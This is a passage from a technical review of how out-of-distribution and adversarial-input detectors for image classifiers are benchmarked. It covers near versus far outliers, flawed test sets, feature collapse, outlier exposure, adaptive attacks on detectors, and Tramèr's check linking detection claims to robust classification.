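| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour method scores 0.05 higher than confidence on far outliers but 0.05 lower on near outliers, which are unseen classes that resemble known ones. Someone who tested only on far outliers would therefore pick the worse method for detecting near ones.

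Far outliers make a detector look better than it is because they differ from normal images in many ways, and the detector may need to pick up only one of these differences. Far outliers are not always easier to detect, however. On CIFAR-100, confidence had an AUROC of 0.803 on near outliers and 0.778 on far ones.

Newer detectors show the same gap. *RankOOD* (2025) reports false-positive rates averaging 50% on ImageNet's near sets and 28% on its far sets. Some benchmarks now include even more distant outliers. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds "extreme" outliers, such as microscope images of tissue for a network trained on CIFAR-100. These can reveal a badly broken detector, but averaging the results with those for near outliers would hide failures on the near outliers, which matter most.

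The meaning of "FPR@95" varies between these papers. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positives, so their FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Li and colleagues, discussed below, use the term for the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Mistakes in the test set itself

Outliers used to test a detector must not belong to classes in the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also excluded some popular outlier sets because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial.

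Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, cites earlier work by Bitterwolf and colleagues on widely used outlier sets for ImageNet. In some of these sets, more than half the images showed objects from known classes. If a share q of the supposed outliers are really normal images, and the detector treats them as such, the measured AUROC is

(1 − q)A + q/2,

where A is the AUROC on the real outliers. A detector with A = 0.95 would appear to have only 0.725 if half the outliers were mislabelled.

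Balachandran found a different mistake in his own test of a document classifier. He had used memos as the outliers, but both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector included memos. The detector therefore treated memos as normal, and its AUROC was 0.326. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

A quick check for this mistake is to remove the suspect class from the data used to fit the detector, without retraining the network. Balachandran tried this on 20 deliberately flawed tests with CIFAR images. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.78 before the removal and 0.81 to 1.00 after. The 20 tests used only four networks, so they are not independent. Still, an AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to check the test before concluding that the detector failed.

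Tuning can also make a result too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues tuned each detector on outliers from classes that didn't appear in the final test. This is fairer than tuning on the test set, but it still assumes that outliers are available for tuning.

### When dogs look like cats

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors solve the wrong problem. A distance score measures how unusual an input's activations are, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution.

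The simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images from those classes correctly, but the Mahalanobis AUROC for detecting dogs as outliers was only 0.537.

If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 6.5% of the dogs, compared with 5% if images were flagged at random.

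Li and colleagues plot the dog and cat activations along the two main directions of variation, where they overlap. The other 510 directions could still contain a difference that Mahalanobis distance misses. Li and colleagues don't report training a classifier on labelled dog and cat activations, which would have tested this. The example is good evidence that the distance score fails, but weaker evidence that every detector using these activations must fail.

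Confidence can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

### Splitting the error on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet to find out why distance scores fail on larger problems: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. They used three outlier sets. ImageNet-OOD contains classes from a larger version of ImageNet that don't overlap with the 1,000 training classes, Textures contains patterns such as stripes, and iNaturalist contains nature photographs.

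For each network and outlier set, they measured three AUROCs:

- A_M is the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance with all activations.
- A_S is the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance with selected directions. They found the main directions of variation in the normal images and outliers together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number worked best.
- A_O is the AUROC of an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled activations from both groups and tested on images it had not seen.

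The detector's shortfall from a perfect AUROC then splits into three parts:

1 − A_M = (1 − A_O) + (A_S − A_M) + (A_O − A_S).

Li and colleagues attribute the first part to indistinguishable features, because even the oracle could not separate those images. They attribute the second to irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance, and the third to other causes. For example, if A_M were 0.75, A_S 0.86 and A_O 0.90, the shortfall of 0.25 would consist of 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.11 from irrelevant ones and 0.04 from other causes.

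In the experiment, selecting the relevant directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between the plain distance and the oracle.

The earlier example with 512 independent activations, one of them shifted by 3, also shows why discarding activations can help. If the shifted inputs are outliers, the squared distance from the centre has these AUROCs:

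| Activations used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.58 |
| 32, including the shifted one | 0.76 |
| 32, without the shifted one | 0.50 |

The selection helps only if it keeps the right activation, and an engineer usually can't know which one that is before seeing the outliers. Li and colleagues found the same problem in ViT-S/16. The 32 directions they selected using ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

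Some detectors try to discount irrelevant directions using only normal images. Relative Mahalanobis, for example, subtracts an input's distance to one broad cluster fitted to all classes together. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50, this raised the AUROC on near outliers from 0.554 to 0.770. But Li and colleagues found that on ImageNet-OOD it improved transformers' results little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

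Balachandran's results also suggest that detectors often fail to use information present in the activations. On one ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of two distance scores had 0.635. For a text classifier trained without posts about Macintosh hardware, the corresponding AUROCs for detecting those posts were 0.91 and 0.57. In both cases the linear classifier and the distance scores used the same layer, so most of the distance scores' shortfall came from not being fitted to the directions in that layer that separate outliers from other inputs.

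### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues call 1 − A_O irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might do better than their oracle. The oracle was also trained on a limited number of examples, so it may not even be the best linear classifier.

Suppose two independent Gaussian activations have the same means for normal inputs and outliers, but each has a variance of 1 for normal inputs and 9 for outliers. Because the means are the same, no linear classifier can achieve an AUROC above 0.5. The squared distance from the shared mean has an AUROC of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The linear oracle would therefore put the "irreducible" error at 0.5, although the distance score would reduce it to 0.1.

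The oracle's shortfall is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the irreducible error at that layer. A tester could tighten this estimate by training several kinds of non-linear classifier on the labelled activations and keeping the best result on held-out images. It would still be an upper estimate, since a better classifier might exist.

An earlier layer might also contain differences that the last layer has lost. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested a confidence score at each layer of several vision networks. Using one earlier layer instead of the last usually gave little or no improvement. Combining layers was more useful for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For one version, with ImageNet as the normal data, it raised the average AUROC over four outlier sets from 0.899 to 0.934. Ordinary supervised transformers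 hardly improved.

These results may understate how much information earlier layers contain. Meza De la Jara and colleagues applied each network's output layer to the earlier activations, although it had been trained only on the final activations. A classifier trained for each layer might have separated more outliers.

Choosing the layer in advance is still difficult. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found layers in a ResNet-18 that detected outliers better than the network's output did, but the best layer depended on the type of outlier. Some layers even scored outliers as less anomalous than normal images.

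These objections weaken the claim of irreducibility more than they weaken Li and colleagues' practical point. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of six standard detectors did worse than the linear oracle on all 12 networks compared, and a better oracle would widen that gap.

### Larger networks and more varied training

Detectors achieve strong results on current benchmarks, and better training can improve them. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised the ASH detector's AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822 for near outliers. Its AUROC for far outliers reached 0.961. The training required no outliers, and the network's accuracy also rose slightly.

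Larger pretrained networks help too. DINOv2 is a family of networks that learn general features from 142 million images without labels. Li and colleagues compared its largest version with an ordinary ResNet-50 at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Network and score | ImageNet-OOD missed | Textures missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, confidence | 77% | 66% |
| Largest DINOv2, confidence | 56% | 48% |
| Largest DINOv2, largest output before softmax | 45% | 34% |

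Li and colleagues accept that larger networks learn more useful features but point out that the improvement is slow. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, the linear oracle's shortfall on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05, and standard detectors did considerably worse than the oracle.

Pretraining can also make a test easier by showing the network the outliers in advance. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection often used for pretraining. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, although their accuracy on normal images was about the same. A test with familiar outliers can't show how the detector will handle new ones, though a deployed network may benefit in the same way if its pretraining data cover the outliers it will meet.

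### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure adds a collection of outliers to the training data and teaches the network to be uncertain about them. The loss is

L = average CE(f(x), y) + α · average CE(f(x′), u),

where CE is the cross-entropy, the first average covers normal images x with labels y, and the second covers outliers x′. The target u gives every class the same probability, and α controls how much the outliers count.

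In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, outlier exposure helped most when the test outliers resembled the training ones:

| Training | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far | ImageNet-200: near | ImageNet-200: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

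Both rows show AUROCs for confidence-based detection. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The training outliers for CIFAR-100 were similar to images in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets, and Zhang and colleagues think this explains the large gain there.

Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure improved detection of most unseen classes on CIFAR-10, though not of handwritten digits. Their main objection is that the network's accuracy fell by over 10% on images of known classes with a changed appearance. A network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images may also give low confidence on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell only slightly in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, from 95.1% to 94.6%. An engineer who uses outlier exposure should therefore also measure accuracy on images with a changed appearance.

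Another option is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. This approach may suit a factory camera that records the same few foreign objects every day, but it is much less suitable when outliers are unpredictable.

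### Combined scores, ensembles and density models

Distance and confidence scores sometimes fail on different outliers, so combining them might help. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised confidence score. The sum improved detection of Textures on some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Ensemble methods measure how much several networks disagree about an input, in the hope that they will agree on normal inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects uncertainty about the networks' weights, which shrinks with more training data even though outliers still exist. In a small experiment with a related Bayesian method, more normal training data made outlier detection worse. This is a sound objection to treating disagreement as a measure of whether an input is an outlier, but it doesn't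 show that ensembles are useless with the limited data engineers usually have.

When a detector models the density of normal inputs directly, a more accurate model can be worse at detecting outliers. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal inputs are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers have mean 2 and variance 1. The correct density model flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, with an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 ranks larger numbers as more suspicious, and it reaches an AUROC of about 0.921 only because these outliers are centred above 0.

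Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to a ResNet-50's ImageNet activations, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The fit to normal images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step, so engineers can't judge an outlier detector by how well it fits normal data.

Generative image models have related problems. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its reconstruction loss as the detector score. This method detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures, partly because the model could often reconstruct patterns it had never seen in training.

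### Training that preserves distances

Li and colleagues don't test the remedy aimed most directly at feature collapse, the kind of training constraint proposed in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Ideally, any two inputs x and x′ would satisfy

a|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ b|x − x′|,

with a and b both positive. The lower bound prevents collapse, while the upper bound prevents small changes in an input from causing very large changes in its activations.

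Residual networks can be built to limit how much they shrink the distances between inputs. A residual layer adds g(x) to its input x. If g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1, the layer multiplies them by at least 1 − c. For ten layers with c = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. With c = 0.1 it is about 0.35, but each layer can then change its input much less, which may make classification harder.

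The lower bound also can't hold for every possible image in the CIFAR-10 example, because some different images must share the same activations. The constraint can only hold approximately or for a more limited set of images.

Even perfect preservation of distances might not help with near outliers. If a dog photograph is closer in pixel values to several cat photographs than those are to one another, preserving distances keeps it among them. The method should be more useful for outliers that look very different from all normal images but have been collapsed into a cluster by ordinary training. The method needs separate tests on near and far outliers, with classification accuracy also reported.

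### Outliers and errors are different targets

A standard outlier test counts every image of a known class as normal, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. The detector gets credit for passing a dog that the network mistook for a cat. Someone who wants to catch wrong labels needs a different target:

| Image | Network's label | Outlier test counts as correct | Error detector should |
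|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | Dog | Passing it | Pass it |
| Ordinary dog | Cat | Passing it | Flag it |
| Blurred dog | Dog | Passing it, if the test treats blurred dogs as normal | Pass it |
| Blurred dog | Cat | Passing it, if the test treats blurred dogs as normal | Flag it |
| Fox | Cat | Flagging it | Flag it |

Tests that treat altered images of known classes as normal are called full-spectrum tests, after *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). Zhang and colleagues built one for ImageNet using corrupted images, images in other styles, such as drawings, and newly collected photographs. On this test, the AUROC of the confidence score fell from 0.760 to 0.608 for near outliers and from 0.852 to 0.723 for far ones. For near outliers, AUROC also fell by more than 0.10 for most other detectors.

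Zhang and colleagues see this as a weakness of the detectors, because a person would still recognise a blurred dog as a dog. That criticism is fair if the network also classifies the image correctly, but its accuracy on the enlarged set of known classes was only 54%, so it misclassified nearly half of the images that the test counted as normal. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably useful warnings. To find out how many, a tester would have to score correctly classified and misclassified images separately.

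Ordinary mistakes can outnumber outliers. The ResNet-50 in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests classified 76.2% of normal images correctly. If 500 of every 10,000 images it received were outliers, it would also misclassify about 2,260 of the other 9,500. A perfect outlier detector would flag all 500 outliers but miss 82% of the wrong labels.

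## Testing the detector on adversarial inputs

Where an outlier or an ordinary mistake falls in activation space is an accidental result of training. An attacker, however, alters an adversarial input deliberately and may know which detector is in use. The same detector can catch nearly all adversarial inputs in one test and almost none in another, depending on what the attacker knows.

### What counts as an in-cluster adversarial input

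*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that is designed to make a model err but looks like a valid input to a person. An in-cluster adversarial input looks like one class to a person, while its activations match another. For example, a photograph may clearly show a dog while its 512 last-layer activations lie among those of real cat photographs. Sabour and colleagues gave an early demonstration of such images in 2016.

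This definition concerns only the outcome, so it covers any way of altering an image. To use it in a test, an engineer has to choose a cutoff for "match", such as being closer to the cat centroid than half of the real cats are. The human judgement is harder to measure. Researchers rarely ask people to look at each image. They limit the size of the alteration instead, and assume that a small one leaves the class visible. There are four common limits:

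| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| L∞ | The largest change to any one colour value |
| L₂ | The length of the whole change, treated as a vector |
| L₁ | The sum of the sizes of all the changes |
| L₀ | The number of values changed |

An L∞ limit of 8/255 means that each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8.

The assumption that an altered input keeps its original class sometimes fails. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points to a published test on handwritten digits with an L₂ limit of 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Under such a limit, an altered 4 can be a valid 9, and accepting it is not an error by the detector.

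### Where adversarial activations land

*Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas, 2020) compared 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 adversarially altered ones. The researchers concatenated the activations from all the hidden layers of a DenseNet, a deep image classifier, and measured each image's distance to the class centroids. Clean images of a class lay closest to its centroid, followed by altered images targeted at that class, and then by images of other classes. The ranking indicates that the attack had moved the altered images towards the target class's cluster.

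Granda and colleagues plot these distances as curves but don't count how many altered images fell inside the normal range. Clean and altered images still differed enough for a detector to use. The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on a small set of hidden units that mattered for the predicted class. It correctly sorted 88% to 96% of CIFAR-10 images into clean and altered, depending on the attack. On a stronger version of the hardest attack, it sorted about 82% correctly at best.

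Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, found a fuller overlap on handwritten digits. They trained a network to gather each class around a fixed centre, altered digits to bring them near the centre of a wrong class, and plotted the activations in two dimensions. The altered digits landed near that centre, as intended. Surprisingly, they also formed tight clusters of their own, although they came from many different classes, and these clusters overlapped the real digits of the target class. The same kind of overlap appeared in an ordinary classifier and in three existing detectors, one of which used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

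Joe and colleagues regard the overlap as a fundamental limitation of existing detectors. This is fair for detectors that measure only the distance to the class centre, but not necessarily for others that use the same activations, because two clusters can overlap in a two-dimensional plot and still be separate in the full space. A probe trained on labelled examples might even do well at detecting a compact group of altered images inside a cluster of real ones.

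On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the activations of some adversarial images stay close to those of their true class, even in the last hidden layer. How far the activations move depends on which type of limit is placed on the alteration. Because the network still mislabels the images that stay close, they probably lie near a class boundary, where low confidence may make them detectable.

This variety helps explain the mixed evidence from earlier studies. Carrara and colleagues found most altered images far from the reference points of normal classes, while Joe and colleagues found theirs among the real digits. Adversarial inputs as a group seem to have no typical location, so a detector's success on one kind of alteration is weak evidence that it will work on another.

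### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the tester uses adversarial inputs made to fool only the classifier and reports the share that the detector flags. In an adaptive test, which is harder, the tester checks for each image whether any permitted alteration both changes the label and avoids the flag.

Let m(x̂) be 1 if the network misclassifies the altered image x̂ and the detector doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise. With a limit e on the size of the alteration, the two miss rates are

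fixed = average over images x of m(x̂), with one given x̂ for each x,

adaptive = average over images x of the maximum of m(x̂) over all x̂ within e of x.

The maximum of m can be 1 for almost every image even when m is nearly always 0. Suppose that each dog photograph has 1,000 permitted alterations that fool the classifier, and that the detector independently flags each of them with probability 99%. A fixed test with one alteration per photograph would measure a detection rate of about 99%. But the chance that the detector flags all 1,000 alterations of a photograph is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Nearly every photograph therefore has at least one alteration that an attacker could use to fool the classifier undetected.

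The Feature Squeezing detector simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the network's output changes. In the published CIFAR-10 results that Granda and colleagues cite, it caught every image from one fixed attack, Carlini–Wagner, but only 21% of those from another, FGSM. Joe and colleagues rebuilt the detector and tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade it. Under an L₂ limit, the same kind that applied to the Carlini–Wagner images, they found an undetected adversarial version of practically every image.

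Mahalanobis distance does no better against adaptive attacks. In Armenta's fixed tests on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis scores from several layers had an average AUROC of 0.937. In Joe and colleagues' adaptive tests of a Mahalanobis detector, with an L∞ limit close to 8/255, the AUROC was 0.06 or lower. The two studies used different networks, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The altered images therefore scored as more normal than almost all the real ones. This is possible because the Mahalanobis score rates the class mean as the most normal point, although real inputs almost never lie near it. A defender could also flag inputs that score as too normal, but that would be a new detector and would need its own adaptive test.

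Even a careful adaptive test can overestimate a detector's performance. The tester can't try every permitted alteration, so they have to search for ones that evade the detector and may miss some. The measured miss rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate. Stronger adaptive tests later overturned the results of many published detectors.

### Training adversarial activations into their own cluster

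Joe and colleagues propose to remove the overlap by changing the network itself. Their training procedure gives each class a fixed centre in feature space and adds one extra centre, at the origin, for adversarial activations. It then repeats these steps:

1. Generate altered images against the current network and detector.
2. Give the "adversarial" label to those that land inside the accepted region of a wrong class. The rest keep their original label.
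3. Update the network so that clean and altered images all move closer to the centres for their labels.

After training, the network assigns a new image to the class with the nearest centre. The detector flags the image if its distance from that centre exceeds the class's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of clean images in that class.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images for which an adaptive test found an adversarial version that the detector missed. The attacker accepted any wrong label. The L∞ limits use a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is about 8/255. The second column of results is for the same method without the extra centre. The third is for adversarial training, which trains an ordinary classifier on altered images with their correct labels. Its detector flags inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence.

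| Limit | Separate cluster | No separate cluster | Adversarial training | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 | 40% | 55% | 44% | 100% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 80% | 100% |
| L₂, 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| L₁, 50 | 72% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| L₀, 20 | 53% | 60% | 53% | 76% |

On CIFAR-10, the separate cluster lowered the attacker's success by 7 to 28 points compared with the same method without it. The gain was largest under the L∞ limit of 0.06, twice the size used in training, and smallest under the L₀ limit. At the size used in training, TRADES, another version of adversarial training, did equally well at 40%.

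On handwritten digits, the attacker's highest success rate was 51% with the separate cluster and 85% without it. But when the attacker changed only 25 pixels, the separate cluster raised the success rate from 12% to 45%.

These are improvements on detectors that fail completely, but attackers still succeed on 40% to 72% of images. The improvements also come with lower accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The network classified only 84% of them correctly, compared with 93% for the network behind the Mahalanobis detector. The ranking of the methods also depends on the threshold. In its worst CIFAR-10 test, the separate cluster had an AUROC of 0.32, lower than the worst result for either form of adversarial training.

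### Two detectors from 2026

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, then learns to give the original label to altered images chosen to fool both networks. The detector score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer, and each predicted class has its own threshold.

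They tested it adaptively on CIFAR-10, on house numbers and on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The false-alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%. The table shows the share of successful adversarial inputs that each detector accepted, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 or an L₂ limit of 3.0:

| Dataset | Verifier, L∞ | Verifier, L₂ | Mahalanobis, L∞ | Activation probe, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
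| House numbers | 57% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | 100% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis detector here ignored correlations between activations. The activation probe was a logistic regression, so it belongs to the same family as Gorbett and Blanchard's support vector machine, which was never tested against an adaptive attack.

The verifier does far better than the activation-based detectors under the L∞ limit, although it still accepts more than half of the adversarial inputs. Its L₂ results vary widely between datasets, which the relative sizes of the two limits could explain. In an image with 3,072 colour values, changing every value by the L∞ limit of 8/255 gives an L₂ length of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.7, so an L₂ limit of 3.0 allows a much larger change. For an STL-10 image, which has 96 × 96 pixels, the same calculation gives 5.2. If the networks received STL-10 images at full size,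 the L₂ limit was tighter than the L∞ limit on that dataset, which could explain why the verifier did so much better there. Its near-total failure on the other two datasets may therefore be due as much to the size of the change as to its kind.

Activations contributed little to the detector's performance. During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used recorded activation patterns, one for each class, to choose altered images that resembled the target class internally. When they left these patterns out, the verifier accepted 51% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images instead of 57%, though it became less accurate on clean images. Without training on adaptive examples, which simulate informed attackers, it accepted 99.8% of adversarial images. The improvement came from this training, and the finished detector uses only the verifier's output probabilities.

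A detector built on one network's activations also stops working when an engineer replaces the network. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to reuse such a detector. The detector condenses the activations from four stages of a network into four vectors and learns from the relationships among them. These vectors form a much smaller graph than NeuroTrace's. For a new network, the method trains only the parts that convert the new activations into a form the old detector can use.

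In adaptive tests with an L∞ limit of 8/255, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.877, averaged over three datasets and three pairs of networks. A detector trained from scratch on the new network had 0.840, and the old detector without adaptation had 0.299. When only 1% of the training data was available for the new network, the detector trained from scratch did better than the transferred one (0.789 against 0.764). Using the transferred detector also requires running both networks on every image.

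The detector's AUROC was 0.877, but at the fixed threshold it sorted only 70.8% of images correctly. Among the individual tests, the lowest AUROC, 0.836, came from FGSM, which takes a single step, and the highest, 0.912, came from a 100-step search. This is odd because a longer search should normally find inputs that are at least as hard to detect. The explanation may be harmless, since the search also had to fool the classifier and may have favoured that goal. But the longer searches could also have fallen well short of the worst case.

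### A plausibility check for detection claims

Failing to find an input that fools a detector proves little, so it's useful to be able to judge claims about the detector without attacking it. Tramèr offers a way to do this, by proving that a good enough detector could be turned into a robust classifier. If that classifier would be far better than any researchers have built, the detector's reported results deserve suspicion.

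Take a classifier f, which always outputs a label, and a detector g, which outputs either a label or ⊥, meaning that it rejects the input. In the terms used so far, g is the classifier and its detector combined. Let y be the true label of x, and let d measure the distance between two inputs. The robust error of f at distance e is

R_e(f) = average over x of max 1{f(x̂) ≠ y}, over all x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ e,

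where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. An image counts as a success only if f labels it correctly along with every image within e of it. For the detector, the corresponding quantity is

R_e^det(g) = average over x of max 1{g(x) ≠ y, or g(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥}, over the same x̂.

The detector must label the unaltered image correctly and either reject each altered version or label it correctly. The condition on unaltered images rules out a detector that rejects everything. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error.

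Tramèr's main theorem states that any detector g with robust error β at distance e yields a classifier f with robust error of at most β at distance e/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g gives a label, output it.
2. If g rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within e/2 of x̂ that g accepts, and output the label that g gives to x′.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

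For the proof, suppose that f gives a wrong label to some x̂ within e/2 of an original image x. There are three ways this could happen:

- The detector itself gave x̂ the wrong label. Since x̂ is within e of x, the detector isn't robust on x.
- The wrong label came from an accepted input x′ within e/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e. The detector therefore mislabels an input within e of x, and again isn't robust on x.
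- The label was random because g rejects everything within e/2 of x̂. That region includes x itself, so g rejects an unaltered image, which counts as a failure.

So g fails on every image that f fails on, and averaging over all images gives the theorem. On unaltered images, f makes no more errors than g does, because f copies every label that g outputs.

An example with one-dimensional inputs shows why the distance halves. Suppose a dog is at 0 and a cat is at 10. The detector labels anything within 1 of the dog as "dog" and anything within 1 of the cat as "cat", and rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 8, because a dog moved by 8 still falls short of 9, where the detector starts labeling inputs "cat".

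If an attacker moves the dog to 4, the new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds that the only accepted inputs are dogs, and answers "dog". If the attacker moves the dog to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and could return either label. The guarantee therefore covers moves of up to 4, half the detector's distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect up to 2k errors in a message can correct up to k errors.

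### From a robust classifier back to a detector

Conversely, Tramèr turns a classifier f with robust error β at distance e/2 into a detector with robust error of at most β at distance e. The detector runs f on the input x̂ and searches for any input within e/2 of x̂ that f labels differently. If one exists, the detector rejects x̂; otherwise, it outputs f's label for x̂.

Suppose f is robust at distance e/2 on an image x. Then f gives the correct label to every input within e/2 of x, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. If the detector also accepted some x̂ within e of x and gave it a wrong label, f would give that wrong label to every input within e/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ lies within e/2 of both, so f would have to give it both labels, which is impossible.

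In the one-dimensional example, a classifier that switches from "dog" to "cat" at 5 is robust at distance 4. The construction rejects every input from 1 up to 9, which makes it almost identical to the detector we started with.

The theorem is stated for any measure of distance, but its proof needs a midpoint, which some measures don't provide. This makes little practical difference for the usual limits on changes to images. More importantly, the first construction preserves the detector's accuracy on unaltered images, whereas this one guarantees only the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier that is robust on 79% of images might therefore yield a detector that accepts and correctly labels only 79% of unaltered ones.

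### What a 90% claim implies

Tramèr imagines two papers about CIFAR-10, one claiming a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ distance of 4/255 and the other claiming a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. By the theorem, such a detector yields such a classifier, so the detector claim is at least as strong. Reviewers would treat the classifier claim as a possible breakthrough and check it closely, because the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. They might pay less attention to the detector claim, because many researchers regard detection as the easier task.

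The 79% figure dates from 2021, so anyone using the check now should look up the best current classifier for the same dataset and distance, and find out whether it used additional training data.

Despite this result, the option to reject inputs can still improve robustness. By the converse, the classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 yields a detector with at least 79% at 8/255. When it had to label every image, the same classifier had 59% at 10/255, and so at least 59% at 8/255. In principle, rejection could therefore raise robust accuracy at 8/255 to 79% from somewhere between 59% and 79%. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the published detection rates suggest.

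### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers didn't report robust error directly, so he bounded it using

robust error ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + error rate on unaltered images.

For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 at an L₂ distance of 4. These sum to 44%, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best known classifier at a distance of 2 had a robust accuracy of 10%.

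The 14 include three of the activation-based scores described earlier:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance e | Claimed robust accuracy at e | Best classifier at e/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | L₂, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L₂, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |

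Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The gap was at least 11 points for nine of them but only 2, 4 and 7 points for the other three, so Tramèr's description of the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art is true of most of them.

Most of the papers used fixed tests, and Tramèr treated their results as if they described the worst case. A paper that reported only how well its detector caught certain known attacks may have been quite accurate, so it would also be unfair to read all 12 claims as false. The check shows what goes wrong when a reader takes those numbers as a measure of security.

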